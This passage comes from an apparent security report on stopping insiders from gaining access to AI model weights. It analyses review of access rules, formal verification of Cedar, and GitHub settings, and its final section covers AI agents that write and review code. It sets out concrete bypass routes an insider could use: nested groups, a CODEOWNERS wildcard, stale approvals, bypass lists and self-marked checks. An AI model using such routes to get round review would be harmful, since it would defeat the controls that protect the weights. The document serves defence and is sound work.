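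The validator works only if somebody runs it, so the pipeline should make it a required check. Even then, its guarantee covers only requests that fit the schema. If the schema marks `managedDevice` as required, the original rule passes validation, and the hole reappears whenever the service omits the value. Cutler and colleagues also exclude cases where a rule or request refers to a user or resource missing from the data given to Cedar.

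Some mistakes cause no error. The example schema declares that teams exist but doesn't name them, so a forbid rule with the misspelt team name "contracters" would pass validation and apply to nobody. A unit test with an actual contractor's account would find the mistake.

### How Cedar's makers tested it

Even correct access rules can produce wrong decisions if the engine evaluates them incorrectly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how a team mostly at AWS tried to prevent this by writing Cedar twice. One version is a model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the other is the program people use, written in the programming language Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust program has 15,693, not counting tests.

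The team proved several properties of the model, including that it denies requests by default, that forbid rules override permit rules, and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision. They also proved that a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error, such as comparing text with a number. During this work, they found four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

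These proofs cover the Lean model, not the Rust program. The team compared the two using differential testing, giving both the same input and looking for different answers. They generated millions of random rules, users and requests, and ran each kind of test for six hours a day. They also tested some properties of the Rust program directly. Together these tests found 21 more bugs. In one case the two versions disagreed about which network addresses were valid, which could affect a rule that allows access only from the company's offices.

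The team also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. Several involved badly formed input that the tests didn't generate. The most worrying for access control was an error in how the Rust program implemented `in`, the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The permit rule for weights-team depends entirely on this operator. The developers fixed all nine bugs, and publishing them makes the rest of the account more believable. But the bugs show that a program can match the proved model on millions of random inputs and still contain errors.

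This is strong evidence, by the usual standards of access-control software, that Cedar's engine works correctly. It doesn't show that the rules a company writes are right, because Cedar will also correctly enforce a rule that gives the wrong team access to model weights.

### Cedar's speed against Rego and OpenFGA

Cutler and colleagues also compared Cedar's decision speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source system that bases access on relationships between users and resources. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, and they wrote some of the rules for the competing systems themselves.

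The benchmark used three example applications, for sharing documents, hosting code and keeping to-do lists. For each application and size, it generated 200 random sets of users and resources and made 500 requests to each set, for a total of 100,000. The tests all ran on the same type of AWS server and confirmed that the three systems gave the same answers. The timings covered only the decision itself, with all the rules and data already in memory.

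On average across the sizes, Cedar's median time was 28.7 to 35.2 times shorter than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times shorter than Rego's, depending on the application. In the document-sharing example with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the medians were about 5 microseconds for Cedar, 219 for OpenFGA and 676 for Rego.

The choice of examples favoured Cedar somewhat. All three involve groups within groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle directly, whereas in Rego the policy writer has to write out the search. The researchers acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out all memberships beforehand, though some access logic then moves out of the policy. They also note that OpenFGA's in-memory storage is mainly for debugging and that its developers had not optimised it.

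The difference in speed is probably real, but it hardly matters for protecting model weights. Even the slowest of those medians is under a millisecond, and copying a large model's weights takes far longer. There is even more time to check a pull request. Speed matters for services that decide thousands of requests a second, but a company choosing an engine to protect its weights should care more about whether its staff can read the rules and find mistakes in them.

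### Comparing access before and after a change

Unit tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of. Cedar can also translate two versions of a set of rules into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that searches for a request which one version allows and the other denies. The solver either returns such a request or shows that the versions are equivalent. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, the solver found that a rewritten rule meant to stop interns from creating to-do lists also stopped them from viewing their own. In the researchers' tests, a comparison took 75 milliseconds on average. No such method can work for every pair of Rego policies, because Rego is too expressive. For reviewers, an example such as "this change lets a contractor read the weights" would be much easier to judge than the edited rule. But the solver compares only rules, and Cedar treats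 group membership as data. If j.novak adds herself to weights-team, the solver will correctly report that the rules are equivalent, so a person still has to notice the new name.

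## What review catches and what it misses

A reviewer of an access change mostly reads the changed lines, the author's description and Terraform's plan. Errors that show in a line or two are therefore the easiest to catch. Here are five, as they might appear in a pull request to access-rules:

| Error | Example | Why a reviewer can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard permission | The documentation team gets read access to `model-*` | The asterisk matches every name that starts with "model-", including model-weights |
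| Wrong recipient | A grant of weights-reader goes to `web-team` | The web team has no work that involves the weights |
| Missing expiry | A grant for a two-week audit has no `expires` line | The author's own description mentions two weeks |
| Administrator rights by default | The template for new accounts contains `default_role: admin` | Every new employee would become an administrator |
| Unexplained request by one insider | j.novak adds herself to weights-team and describes the change as "update list" | She gives no reason, and nobody else has asked for the change |

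Automated rules can also catch the first four. The fifth, which matters most against insiders, needs a person who knows roughly what j.novak works on. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, describes a real case at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap. A contractor with access to the repository pushed a change that redirected cryptocurrency to themself. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught it.

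A missing expiry is probably the hardest of the five to notice, because the reviewer has to think of a line that isn't there. Requiring an `expires` field on every grant helps, because the author of a permanent grant then has to write "never", and a reviewer can object to it.

### Visible errors in merged code

None of the studies in this section measures the review of access rules inside an AI developer. They mostly cover open-source projects, and several examine finished files with no information about who reviewed them. They do show that easily visible errors often survive.

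In *The Seven Sins* (2019), Rahman, Parnin and Williams read 1,726 infrastructure scripts and identified seven "security smells", which are patterns that suggest a weakness without proving that anyone could exploit it. One is "admin by default", which *IntelliSA* (2026) defines as granting administrative privileges to default users. The three researchers then wrote a program to find the patterns and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. It reported 21,201 smells, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. Hard-coded secrets stayed in the files for a median of 20 months, although a password in plain text is easy to see.

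The total is probably too high. In a summary with the same title, Patel (2021) reports that the program's average precision was 0.99 on 140 scripts that students had checked by hand, so nearly all its warnings there were correct. Reis, Abreu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter*, tried the program on a larger, different set of projects and sent 228 of its warnings to the projects' maintainers. Judging by the maintainers' answers, only 28% were correct, but just 33 replies were usable. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 250 warnings themselves, they accepted 64%. Even at 28%, almost 6,000 of the original warnings would be correct. Rahman and colleagues reported 1,000 of their findings to the projects, and developers agreed to fix 148 of the 212 they answered.

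*Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* reports more encouraging results on access from an automated scan of 812 open-source Terraform projects. Files for AWS and Google Cloud passed almost 99% of the checks for administrator rights given by default. Azure files passed only 32%, but there were only 96 of these checks on Azure, compared with 9,914 on AWS. Pass rates for the broader category of access policies were 83% on AWS, 79% on Azure and 72% on Google Cloud.

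In that category, 236 checks tested whether an Azure storage account had public access turned off, and only one passed. This is worrying for anyone who stores model weights. An engineer has to add a setting to turn public access off, so a reviewer would again have to notice a missing line. The scanner reads only the Terraform files, and some of these projects may have restricted access by other means.

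Neither study can show what share of errors reviewers catch, because the finished files don't include bad changes that reviewers rejected. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) comes closer because it covers 349,156 infrastructure pull requests, including ones that maintainers rejected. Its labels also record whether a change broadened permissions, judged by the access it would actually grant. But it measures success by whether the change was merged, and a reviewer may merge a broader permission because they overlooked it or because they thought it was justified.

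Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?*, examined infrastructure files that three inspectors had each checked for smells. At least one inspector disagreed with the others in 46.3% of cases, and "admin by default" was among the patterns they interpreted most differently. At the invented developer, if two of the security team's six members take a relaxed view of administrator rights, an author from outside the team can ask those two for a review. The company can reduce this problem by writing down which permissions count as administrator rights.

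### A three-line change that lets in contractors

Some errors can't be seen in the changed lines at all. Suppose that a year ago the company added a whole group, eval-tools, to weights-team. Its four members maintain the software for testing models, and they inherited weights-reader along with everyone else in weights-team. That brought the number of people who can read the weights from 12 to 16. Now someone opens this pull request on a different file:

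```
  group: eval-tools
  members:
    - d.haddad
    # and three more names
+ includes:
+   # need the test scripts until June
+   - spring-contractors
```

The three new lines don't mention the weights, and the comment is true, because the contractors do need the test scripts. However, groups pass their access down:

```
spring-contractors
  -> eval-tools
    -> weights-team
      -> weights-reader on model-weights
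```

If there are nine contractors, 25 people can now read the weights. The plan doesn't show this, because it lists only the addition of spring-contractors to eval-tools. The automated rule about weights-reader grants doesn't catch the change either, just as it didn't catch j.novak's new membership. Two approvers could read the whole change carefully and still approve it.

The change may also make it easier to give outsiders access to the weights later. Suppose an office manager can add people to spring-contractors through the personnel system, without a pull request. Merging the change then reduces the number of people needed to grant that access from three to one.

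A fairly simple remedy is for the pipeline to expand every group, before and after the change, and add the result to the pull request:

```
People who can read model-weights
  now:    16
  after:  25
  new:    all 9 members of spring-contractors
```

A reviewer who knows nothing about the group structure would stop at this. The company could also forbid groups inside weights-team and list every person by name. That seems the better rule for a list this short, because it takes only a few minutes of typing and prevents anyone outside the security team from adding people by editing another group.

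### The Cloudflare outage

The expanded list covers only access, but a permission change can have other effects. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019. It traced the outage to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025).

Database users at Cloudflare already had implicit access to a set of underlying tables through a shared system account. At 11:05 UTC, engineers made this access explicit so that the database could apply limits and permissions to each user separately. As a side effect, users could now see descriptions of those tables, such as their column names.

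One program regularly queried the database for the columns of a particular table and used the results to build a file for detecting bots. The query named the table but not its database, so once the underlying tables became visible, it returned their columns too, which more than doubled the number of rows. The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic normally used about 60 entries in the file and accepted at most 200, so it failed when the larger file arrived.

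Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Engineers were slow to find the cause partly because they had been introducing the change gradually, which is normally a precaution. The program rebuilt its file every five minutes, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the query. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack.

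A reviewer of the permission change would have seen a security improvement that let nobody read data they couldn't already read. To predict the outage, they would have needed to know about an old query in another system and the assumptions built into it. Cloudflare doesn't discuss whether anyone reviewed the change, so this isn't a documented failure of review, but a more careful reading of the text seems unlikely to have helped. The company's planned fixes are mostly meant to contain such failures, for example by checking its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

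Access review can miss a change that exposes model weights indirectly. Suppose a backup program copies everything it can read into an archive that 200 engineers can open. Giving that program the weights-reader role looks prudent because it protects against losing the weights. The expanded list of who can read the weights would show one new reader, a program the company has trusted for years. But by the next morning, the weights would be in the archive, where all 200 engineers could open them. When the new reader is a program, a reviewer should also ask where it sends what it reads.

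### Defects that reviewers missed in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared code reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system with 404,878 public code reviews between 2011 and 2019. To find reviews that caught a defect, they searched reviewers' comments for 105 terms such as "permission" and "privilege", then checked the results by hand, which left 516 reviews. To find reviews that missed one, they traced 239 security defects that developers fixed later back to the changes that introduced them. Reviewers had approved those changes in 374 reviews.

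The sample contained 66 defects in access control, and reviewers had missed 58 of them, or 88%. The researchers collected missed and caught defects separately, so that percentage depends on how many reviews of each kind they happened to find and can't show how often reviewers miss such defects. It is fairer to compare access control's share of each group, which was about 16% of the missed defects and under 2% of the caught ones.

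At the other extreme, reviewers caught all 53 of the sample's defects that involved calling functions programmers know to be dangerous. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers do well when a few lines reveal the problem and badly when they need to understand much more of the program. Similarly, `model-*` is suspicious on its own, but a reviewer needs more context to see the problem with the three lines about contractors.

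These results may not fully apply to access rules, because the defects were in program code, which is harder to read than a list of names. The search would also have missed cases where a reviewer caught an access problem without using one of the 105 terms. Still, the choice of search terms alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Security may also get little attention in ordinary review. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis by Yu and colleagues of 430,000 comments from open-source communities, in which less than 1% of the discussion was about security defects. That is a reason not to assume that a general code reviewer will think about access, though perhaps most of those changes had no security defects to discuss.

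In the Chromium OS data, the best predictor of whether reviewers would miss a defect was the number of directories the change touched, with more directories making a miss more likely. An insider could exploit this by opening a pull request that renames some groups, moves 30 files and adds one name to weights-team. The security team can refuse to review reorganisations and new access in the same pull request. If an author claims to have only moved text, the plan should contain no additions, which takes seconds to check.

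Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before were more likely to catch a defect in it, but those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to. The researchers suggest fatigue and haste as possible reasons. For a repository like access-rules, this favours a small, stable group of reviewers who don't also have to approve dozens of unrelated changes a week.

### False reasons and collusion

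Suppose j.novak asks to join weights-team and writes that she needs the weights to reproduce a fault, with a link to the fault report. The report exists, but she wrote it herself that morning. The new line in the policy file is correct, it names the right group, and the grant has an expiry date. The text would be identical whether or not her reason was true, so reviewers can't tell from it whether this is a request they should approve or whether they would be helping her steal the weights.

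A reviewer can settle this only by asking someone else, such as the engineer who runs the system with the supposed fault. The reviewer should find that person independently, not through a contact given in the request. This takes perhaps ten minutes, which is manageable for a list that changes a few times a month.

Collusion is harder to deal with. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* excludes two cases from the framework's scope: a bad change that looks harmless enough to fool a reviewer, and two trusted people who agree to write and approve one. SLSA treats the agreement of two trusted people as a stand-in for what the company intends. Any approval rule has to make a similar assumption, and requiring a third or fourth person only increases the number of people who must collude. An approver may also understand exactly what a senior executive's request does and approve it anyway, even if the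 two are not friends.

Review is still of some use here because it keeps a record of j.novak's stated reason, which an investigator can later compare with what she did with the weights.

### How much a second reviewer adds

In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers had no significant effect on whether they caught a security defect (p = 0.67), so adding reviewers may not reduce missed errors. One possible reason is that reviewers tend to miss the same things. Riskier changes may also attract more reviewers, which could hide a real benefit.

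Suppose 100 bad changes arrive and each of two reviewers would miss 40 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 40% of the 40 the first missed, so 16 get past both. If they miss the same changes, all 40 get past both.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Perhaps 30 of the 100 changes work through nested groups that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer misses 10 of the other 70 through ordinary carelessness. Each still misses 40 in total. The chance that both overlook the same visible error is 1/7 × 1/7, or about 2%, so together they miss 1 or 2 of the 70 and all 30 of the nested ones. All the figures in this table are invented:

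| Assumption | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| 30 changes that nobody can see | 40 | 31 | 30 |
| Identical blind spots | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the middle row, the second reviewer removes most of the careless mistakes and the third adds almost nothing. These figures could overstate the benefit of extra reviewers, because people may read a change less carefully when they know a colleague will also check it.

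The calculation also treats bad changes as accidents. An insider who has been at the company for a while will know what reviewers overlook and can choose that kind of change. Against such an insider, the 30 changes that nobody can see matter far more than the average.

The second reviewer is more useful if they check something different from the first. The first could read the text and the plan, while the second works only from the expanded list of who can read the weights and confirms the reason for each new name. In the contractor example, the first reviewer would probably approve the change, but the second would see nine unfamiliar names.

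## Who may change the review rules

The invented developer's two-approval rule for access-rules is itself a setting, and anyone who can change it alone can also get at the weights alone. On GitHub it is really a combination of several settings, with different people able to edit each:

| Where the rule is | What it controls | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Code-owners file | Whose review a changed file needs | Anyone with write access, subject to the repository's review rules |
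| Branch protection | How many approvals and which checks a merge needs | Repository administrators, or people with the "edit repository rules" permission |
| Repository ruleset | The same, plus approvals from particular teams | The same people |
| Organisation ruleset | The same, for many repositories at once | Organisation administrators, or people with a special permission |
| Bypass list | Who may ignore a ruleset | Whoever can edit that ruleset |
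| Automated checks in a policy repository | What a change may contain | Whoever can get a change merged there |

Rulesets are GitHub's newer alternative to branch protection. Several can apply to a branch at once, and GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that anyone who can read the repository can view them. Only the code-owners file and the automated checks are stored as ordinary files that go through review. The other rules are on settings pages, where an administrator can normally save a change without anyone else's approval.

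### The code-owners file

A code-owners file lists which people or teams must review changes to which files. GitHub's *About code owners* states that anyone with write access to the repository can edit it. An edit doesn't affect who must review the pull request that makes it, because GitHub applies the version on the branch the pull request would merge into. If j.novak opens a pull request that makes her the owner of the group files and adds her to weights-team, the security team still has to review it.

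She could do it in two steps, though. Suppose she first opens a pull request called "add default owner", which adds the last line here:

```
/groups/     @example/security
/grants/     @example/security
/.github/    @example/security
*            @example/platform
```

GitHub uses the last line that matches a file, and the asterisk matches everything, so the new line removes the security team as owner of all three folders. These include .github, which holds the code-owners file itself. After the merge, the platform team owns the list of people who can read the weights. The same line would have been harmless at the top of the file, because the security team's lines would have come later and overridden it.

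The security team would have to approve that first pull request, but only because the third line makes the team the owner of .github. For this reason, GitHub recommends naming an owner for the code-owners file. A company should protect the .github folder even if it keeps the file elsewhere, because GitHub looks there first and uses the first code-owners file it finds.

Simple mistakes can also leave a file without an owner. GitHub skips any line in the CODEOWNERS file with invalid syntax, assigns no owner if the line names a team that doesn't exist, and ignores the whole CODEOWNERS file if it is over 3 MB. A misspelt team name could therefore let anyone with write access approve changes to the grants. GitHub reports syntax errors through its API, so a daily job can check for them.

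Even a correct code-owners file can't require two approvals from the security team, which is the rule the invented developer wants. If a file has several owners, one owner's approval is enough. A company that requires two approvals and a code owner's review is therefore guaranteed only one approval from the security team, and the other can come from anyone with write access. The merge still takes three people, but an insider has to persuade only one member of the security team. The "required reviewers" setting in a ruleset can require up to ten approvals from each of up to 15 teams for particular files, so the company can use it to require two from the security team.

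### Approvals that survive later edits

Suppose two reviewers approve a pull request in which j.novak corrects a comment. Before merging it, she pushes another commit that adds her to weights-team. If the earlier approvals still count, she can merge the new line on her own, without anyone else having read it. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the open-source security group OpenSSF, warns of this kind of "just-in-time attack".

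GitHub has two optional protections. One dismisses approvals when the proposed changes differ from those the reviewers saw. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that this protection also covers changes to the merge base, the common starting point of the two branches. The other keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. With that option alone, j.novak would need only one person, rather than two, to approve her extra line. GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends dismissing old approvals if a company is worried about people "hijacking" approved pull requests. Reviewing the changes again takes a few minutes for a list that usually changes by one line.

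Reviewers can also edit the change they are reviewing. Suppose e.varga, a member of the security team, pushes an extra line to j.novak's branch and then approves the pull request. She isn't its author, so the ban on authors approving their own pull requests doesn't apply. An approval from one other security team member would bring the total to the required two and, as GitHub describes the settings, also satisfy the rule about the latest push. If j.novak doesn't notice the line, only two people have knowingly or carelessly let it through. To guarantee three people, the company would need its own check that counts the distinct people who wrote or approved the final text.

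By default, anyone with write access can also dismiss a review that requested changes if the reviewer isn't available. j.novak could dismiss the objection of the one reviewer who asked awkward questions, then find two other reviewers. Branch protection has an option to restrict who can dismiss reviews, and GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced the same option for repository rulesets in July 2026.

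### Administrators and bypass lists

Branch protection doesn't apply to repository administrators by default. A company can extend it to them, but they can still edit the rules. Suppose r.tanaka is one of the three organisation administrators. He could disable the ruleset, merge a pull request that adds a friend to weights-team, and enable the ruleset again within a couple of minutes.

Placing the ruleset at the organisation level reduces the number of people who can change it. Repository administrators can't edit such a ruleset from the repository's settings, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*. GitHub's *Managing policies for code governance* describes a higher level, the enterprise, which can contain several organisations. Fewer people can change the rule at each higher level, but some people can still change it even at the enterprise level.

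A bypass list can give roles, teams and apps a standing exception to the rules. GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026) announced that repository rulesets can also list individual users. An administrator can limit an exception to pull requests, which leaves a clear record, but GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that those with the exception can still merge without meeting the rules.

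GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced a more worrying option called an exemption. An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate choice and produces prominent audit signals, whereas an exemption "silently skips enforcement". GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation, such as a program that moves large repositories. If the invented developer exempted a program from the rules on access-rules, whoever controlled that program could write new grants directly to the main branch.

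Exceptions are also easy to miss in an audit. GitHub keeps a 180-day history of changes to a ruleset and lets an administrator download earlier versions. But the download leaves out the bypass list, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. An auditor comparing two downloads would see no difference if r.tanaka had added himself to the list in between. A separate GitHub page shows when people bypassed rules. The company should copy these records somewhere its organisation administrators can't alter, and keep them for longer than 180 days.

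Anyone with write access can set the result of a required check, so j.novak could mark the Open Policy Agent check on her own change as passed. An administrator can prevent this by configuring GitHub to accept the check's result from only one app. GitHub also treats a skipped check as successful, so reviewers should be suspicious of edits to the conditions under which a check runs.

### How many people must cooperate

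Let k(r) be the number of distinct people that a route r requires. The number needed to obtain a permission is the smallest of these:

k = min k(r), over all routes r

At the invented developer, an ordinary merge requires three people, but r.tanaka can lift the review rule and merge alone. The smallest number of people who can merge a change, k, is therefore min(3, 1) = 1. If the company responded to an insider risk by requiring a third approval, an ordinary merge would require four people, but k would still be 1. k rises only when every route that needs the fewest people is changed to require more.

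The formula counts people, not accounts. If e.varga runs a program that opens pull requests from its own account, she can approve them from hers. If one other person also approves, GitHub will show three accounts, but only two people will have taken part.

The formula also ignores how many people could use the easiest route. Suppose the company starts with a repository ruleset that keeps old approvals, and four engineers are administrators of access-rules besides the three organisation administrators. The table below adds one repair at a time and considers only the code host:

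| Repair added | k | Who could act alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Anyone with write access who gets approval for a harmless change, and seven administrators | None |
| Dismiss approvals when the change is edited | 1 | Seven administrators | A new review after each correction |
| Move the rules to the organisation level, with an empty bypass list | 1 | Three organisation administrators | Engineers must ask for changes to settings |
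| Require two people for each organisation administrator login | 2 | Nobody | Routine and urgent work waits for a second person |
| Have the pipeline verify the author and both approvers itself | 3 | Nobody | Signing keys and another program to maintain |

Two of the repairs leave k at one but are still worthwhile, because they take little effort and leave the company with three people to vet and monitor instead of possibly dozens.

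The last repair assumes that the code host can't simply be trusted to enforce the rules. *Rethinking trust in forge based git security* argues that users have to trust code hosts because they can't verify that the rules were enforced. It presents gittuf, a system that lets developers check a repository's security rules independently. Each rule can require signatures from a set number of named people. A rule for one folder can add to the requirements of the rules above it but can't weaken them, according to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026).

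If access-deployer, the pipeline identity, refused to apply any change that failed such a check, r.tanaka could still merge a change adding his friend's name, but the friend would not get access. Each reviewer would need a signing key, and somebody would have to replace lost keys and maintain the checking program. k would be one again if a single engineer could edit that program.

### The chain of authority

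Review also depends on systems outside the code host. Most large companies use an identity provider, a service through which employees log in to their other systems. Its administrators can often reset an employee's password and second factor. One administrator could reset the accounts of an engineer and two reviewers, log in as all three, then write and approve a change. GitHub would record three people even though one person did everything. Signing keys on devices that the reviewers carry would help, as long as the same administrator couldn't register new keys.

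The cloud organisation's root account is more powerful still, because whoever controls it can usually give any account access to the weights without changing the repository. A company can therefore have excellent review rules and still have k = 1 if one person holds both the root password and its second factor.

Company leadership appoints and dismisses the people who hold these accounts. A chief executive with no account on the code host may still be able to tell r.tanaka what to merge, or could replace two cautious members of the security team with people who will approve anything. The first route formally requires two people, but r.tanaka provides little protection if he expects to lose his job for refusing. The formula doesn't measure how freely people can refuse, which matters at least as much as the number of people required when the insider is senior.

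Adding a rule at each level doesn't settle who has final control, because a program has to enforce each rule and somebody administers that program. For example, the company could keep a file that lists who may edit access-rules and protect it with the same two approvals. Another file could restrict the administrator of the program that enforces the first file, but it would need its own program and administrator, and so on.

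If the company instead made a rule that nobody could edit, it would have no way to replace approvers who resign, and whoever controls the servers could probably still install a new system without the rule. Code can count approvals from the security team, but someone has to decide who deserves to be on that team.

### Ending the chain with people

At the top of the chain of permissions, the company needs to share control among several people. It could split credentials, divide the powerful accounts between teams, or involve someone from outside the company.

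The simplest way to require more than one person is to split the credentials. One person can hold the root account's password and another its physical security key, or the company can split a secret cryptographically so that any three of five holders can reconstruct it. Logging in then takes two or three people, but once they have logged in, the person at the keyboard could create a new administrator account that needs only one. Another holder should therefore stay and watch, and every use of the account should alert people who weren't involved.

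Dividing accounts between teams helps only if the teams depend on each other to reach the weights. If the security team reviews changes, the IT department runs the identity provider, and the infrastructure team holds the root account, but each can reach the weights on its own, k is still one. One way to make the teams depend on each other is to have r.tanaka's administrator account work only for an hour after someone in IT activates it. This slows work and uses up some goodwill, and it doesn't restrain the executive to whom all of these teams report.

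Of these options, only an outside party can restrain that executive. The outsider could be an independent board member or an auditor who holds one part of a split credential, under a contract that the executive can't end alone. But outsiders know little about daily work. An auditor who sees a request to add j.novak to weights-team won't know whether she needs to be in that group, and may take two days to answer.

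It seems best to split the credentials of every account that can change the rules, and to involve outsiders only in rare decisions, such as reducing the number of approvals or replacing the security team. Company leadership could still build a separate system and copy the weights to it, but that would take more people than quietly changing a setting, and more of them would wonder why they were doing it.

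### The Rust Project's public access rules

Companies rarely publish their access rules, but some open-source projects do. The Rust Project, which develops the programming language Rust, keeps its rules in a repository called rust-lang/team and manages all access to its main GitHub organisation through it. Its document *Rust teams structure* describes how a program copies merged changes to the project's GitHub teams, mailing lists, chat groups and bots. Most updates happen within minutes, though changes to administrator access for crates.io, Rust's package registry, can take an hour.

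The Rust Project's *Team Maintenance* sets out who must approve what. Two small groups have most of the power: the team-repo-admins, who merge changes to the repository, and the infra-admins, who maintain the project's infrastructure.

| Change | Required approval |
|---|---|
| Someone leaves a team or changes their email address | That person |
| A change to people or teams grants new permissions | A lead of the team, or of a team above it |
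| A team gets access to one of its repositories | A team-repo-admin |
| A repository's configuration or automation changes | An infra-admin |
| A team gets write access to rust-lang/rust, the main repository | An infra-admin and a team-repo-admin |
| The program that processes the files changes | The Infrastructure team |

The rule for the main repository is the most interesting for an AI developer because it requires two groups to agree on the most sensitive access. However, the project says the groups may overlap, and the policy doesn't rule out one person approving for both. An apparently older copy of the Rust Project's *Team Maintenance* also includes branch protections among the settings that infra-admins may approve and merge. If that still applies, a single infra-admin can change the review rules.

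The project is open about this concentration of power. Its infra-admins hold "root" credentials, which also cover the team repository, and the policy says they should use these only when necessary. This limit is a convention between colleagues, so k is one. The Infrastructure team may also give the bots it controls any access they need for their work, according to the Rust Project's *GitHub*.

People apply many of the rules by judgement. The repository doesn't formally record which team owns which code, so the team-repo-admins rely on what they know and ask when in doubt. The project hopes that automation will eventually make the group less necessary.

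The Leadership Council is at the top of the chain, and it nominates and approves the team-repo-admins. Rust Project's *Leadership Council* explains that each top-level team sends representatives to the council. A body that represents many teams therefore chooses the small group that handles the daily work. An AI developer could copy this by letting several departments appoint the people who approve access to the weights, so that no single executive picks them all.

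Kubernetes (2026) keeps organisation and team membership in a similar repository of configuration files, which a program called peribolos applies. The project lists six organisation owners, whose appointments its Steering Committee must confirm. It considers time zones when choosing them, so that someone is available outside North American working hours. Four are on Indian time and two are in North America. Separate coordinators can approve new members, which reduces the owners' routine work. Even so, the project often handles membership requests in batches every two or three working days, according to Kubernetes' *Services and Requests*.

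A delay like that would be acceptable when giving someone new read access to model weights, but not when removing the access of someone who seems to be stealing them.

### A small or a broad group of owners

The company still has to decide how many people should be able to approve changes. The table assumes that each approver has a one in five chance of being unreachable on a given weekend, independently of the others:

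| Approvals required | Smallest sets of people who could approve | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 10% |
| 2 of 6 | 15 | 0.2% |
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 2% |
| 4 of 6 | 15 | 10% |
| 2 of 20 | 190 | Almost zero |

In reality people take the same holidays, so the percentages are probably too low.

With 20 approvers, somebody is nearly always available, but an insider can choose from 190 pairs and needs only one that is careless or sympathetic. Each approver would also see few requests and so lack the familiarity with the file that helped reviewers in the Chromium OS study.

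The best argument for a broad group is that it can make it harder for someone to gain control of the approvers. If a change needs two of three approvers and all three report to one executive, that executive has to pressure or replace only two people. A larger group prevents this only if the number of required approvals grows too, because if any two of 20 can approve, the executive still needs only two. It matters more that the approvers have different managers and that a manager can't quietly replace them.

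A broad group is more useful for noticing bad changes than for approving changes. The required reviewers setting allows a team to be added with zero required approvals, which GitHub describes as adding the team "for visibility". The company could add a team of 20 people from across the organization this way. Any of them could ask why j.novak needs her access, but none could approve it. An executive would then have to worry that any of the 20 might object, and an insider would still have no more potential approvers than before.

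For model weights, requiring approval from three of six people seems about right, with two from the security team and one from a team under a different manager. If nobody belongs to both teams, an ordinary merge takes four people. On some weekends too few approvers would be reachable, but the list changes only a few times a month and most requests can wait until Monday.

Emergencies need a different rule, and it should depend on whether someone is adding or removing access. When the security team suspected c.okafor, looking for another approver would have given him more time to copy the weights. Any one member of the team should be able to suspend anyone's access to the weights without approval, as long as the rest of the team is alerted immediately. A researcher might lose a day's work to a false alarm.

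That power should not include removing approvers. If one person could suspend members of the security team, they could remove everyone except their friends and then get whatever approvals they wanted. Removing an approver should take at least as many people as adding one. If an approver's account appears compromised, the company should pause all approvals until it appoints a replacement.

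## AI systems that write and review the changes

The approval rules described so far assume that people write and review the changes. At some large AI developers, software now does much of both. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. OpenAI says that Codex, its coding agent, reviews every internal pull request. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands, with little supervision.

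Access rules in a repository are ordinary text, so an agent can write and review them too. This could change how many mistakes get through and how many people it takes to obtain a permission.

### How Anthropic reviews code

When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several review agents examine it automatically. Each has one narrow job and can look up related material, including records of past incidents. Clinton prefers this to one general reviewer, partly because the agents "do not share biases and blindspots" and partly because another can catch what a compromised or mistaken agent lets through.

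The claim about blind spots is only partly convincing because he doesn't say whether the agents run on different models. If they are all versions of Claude, they may all misread the same line. As with human reviewers, narrow jobs help most when each agent checks something different. One agent might check the expanded list of who can read the weights, for example.

Anthropic sorts its code into risk tiers and decides how much review to automate for each. It reserves human review for regulated or "truly critical" code, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. Clinton doesn't say which tier access rules fall in. A list of who can read model weights seems critical, but it also looks a lot like routine configuration. Somebody has to decide which tier it belongs to, and the file that records those decisions needs as much protection as the list itself.

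When an agent approves code, Anthropic logs the approval and the reasoning behind it. People later check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards risky changes. New review agents start in "shadow mode", in which they only post comments for a person to approve. The security team also tests them by trying to insert malicious changes.

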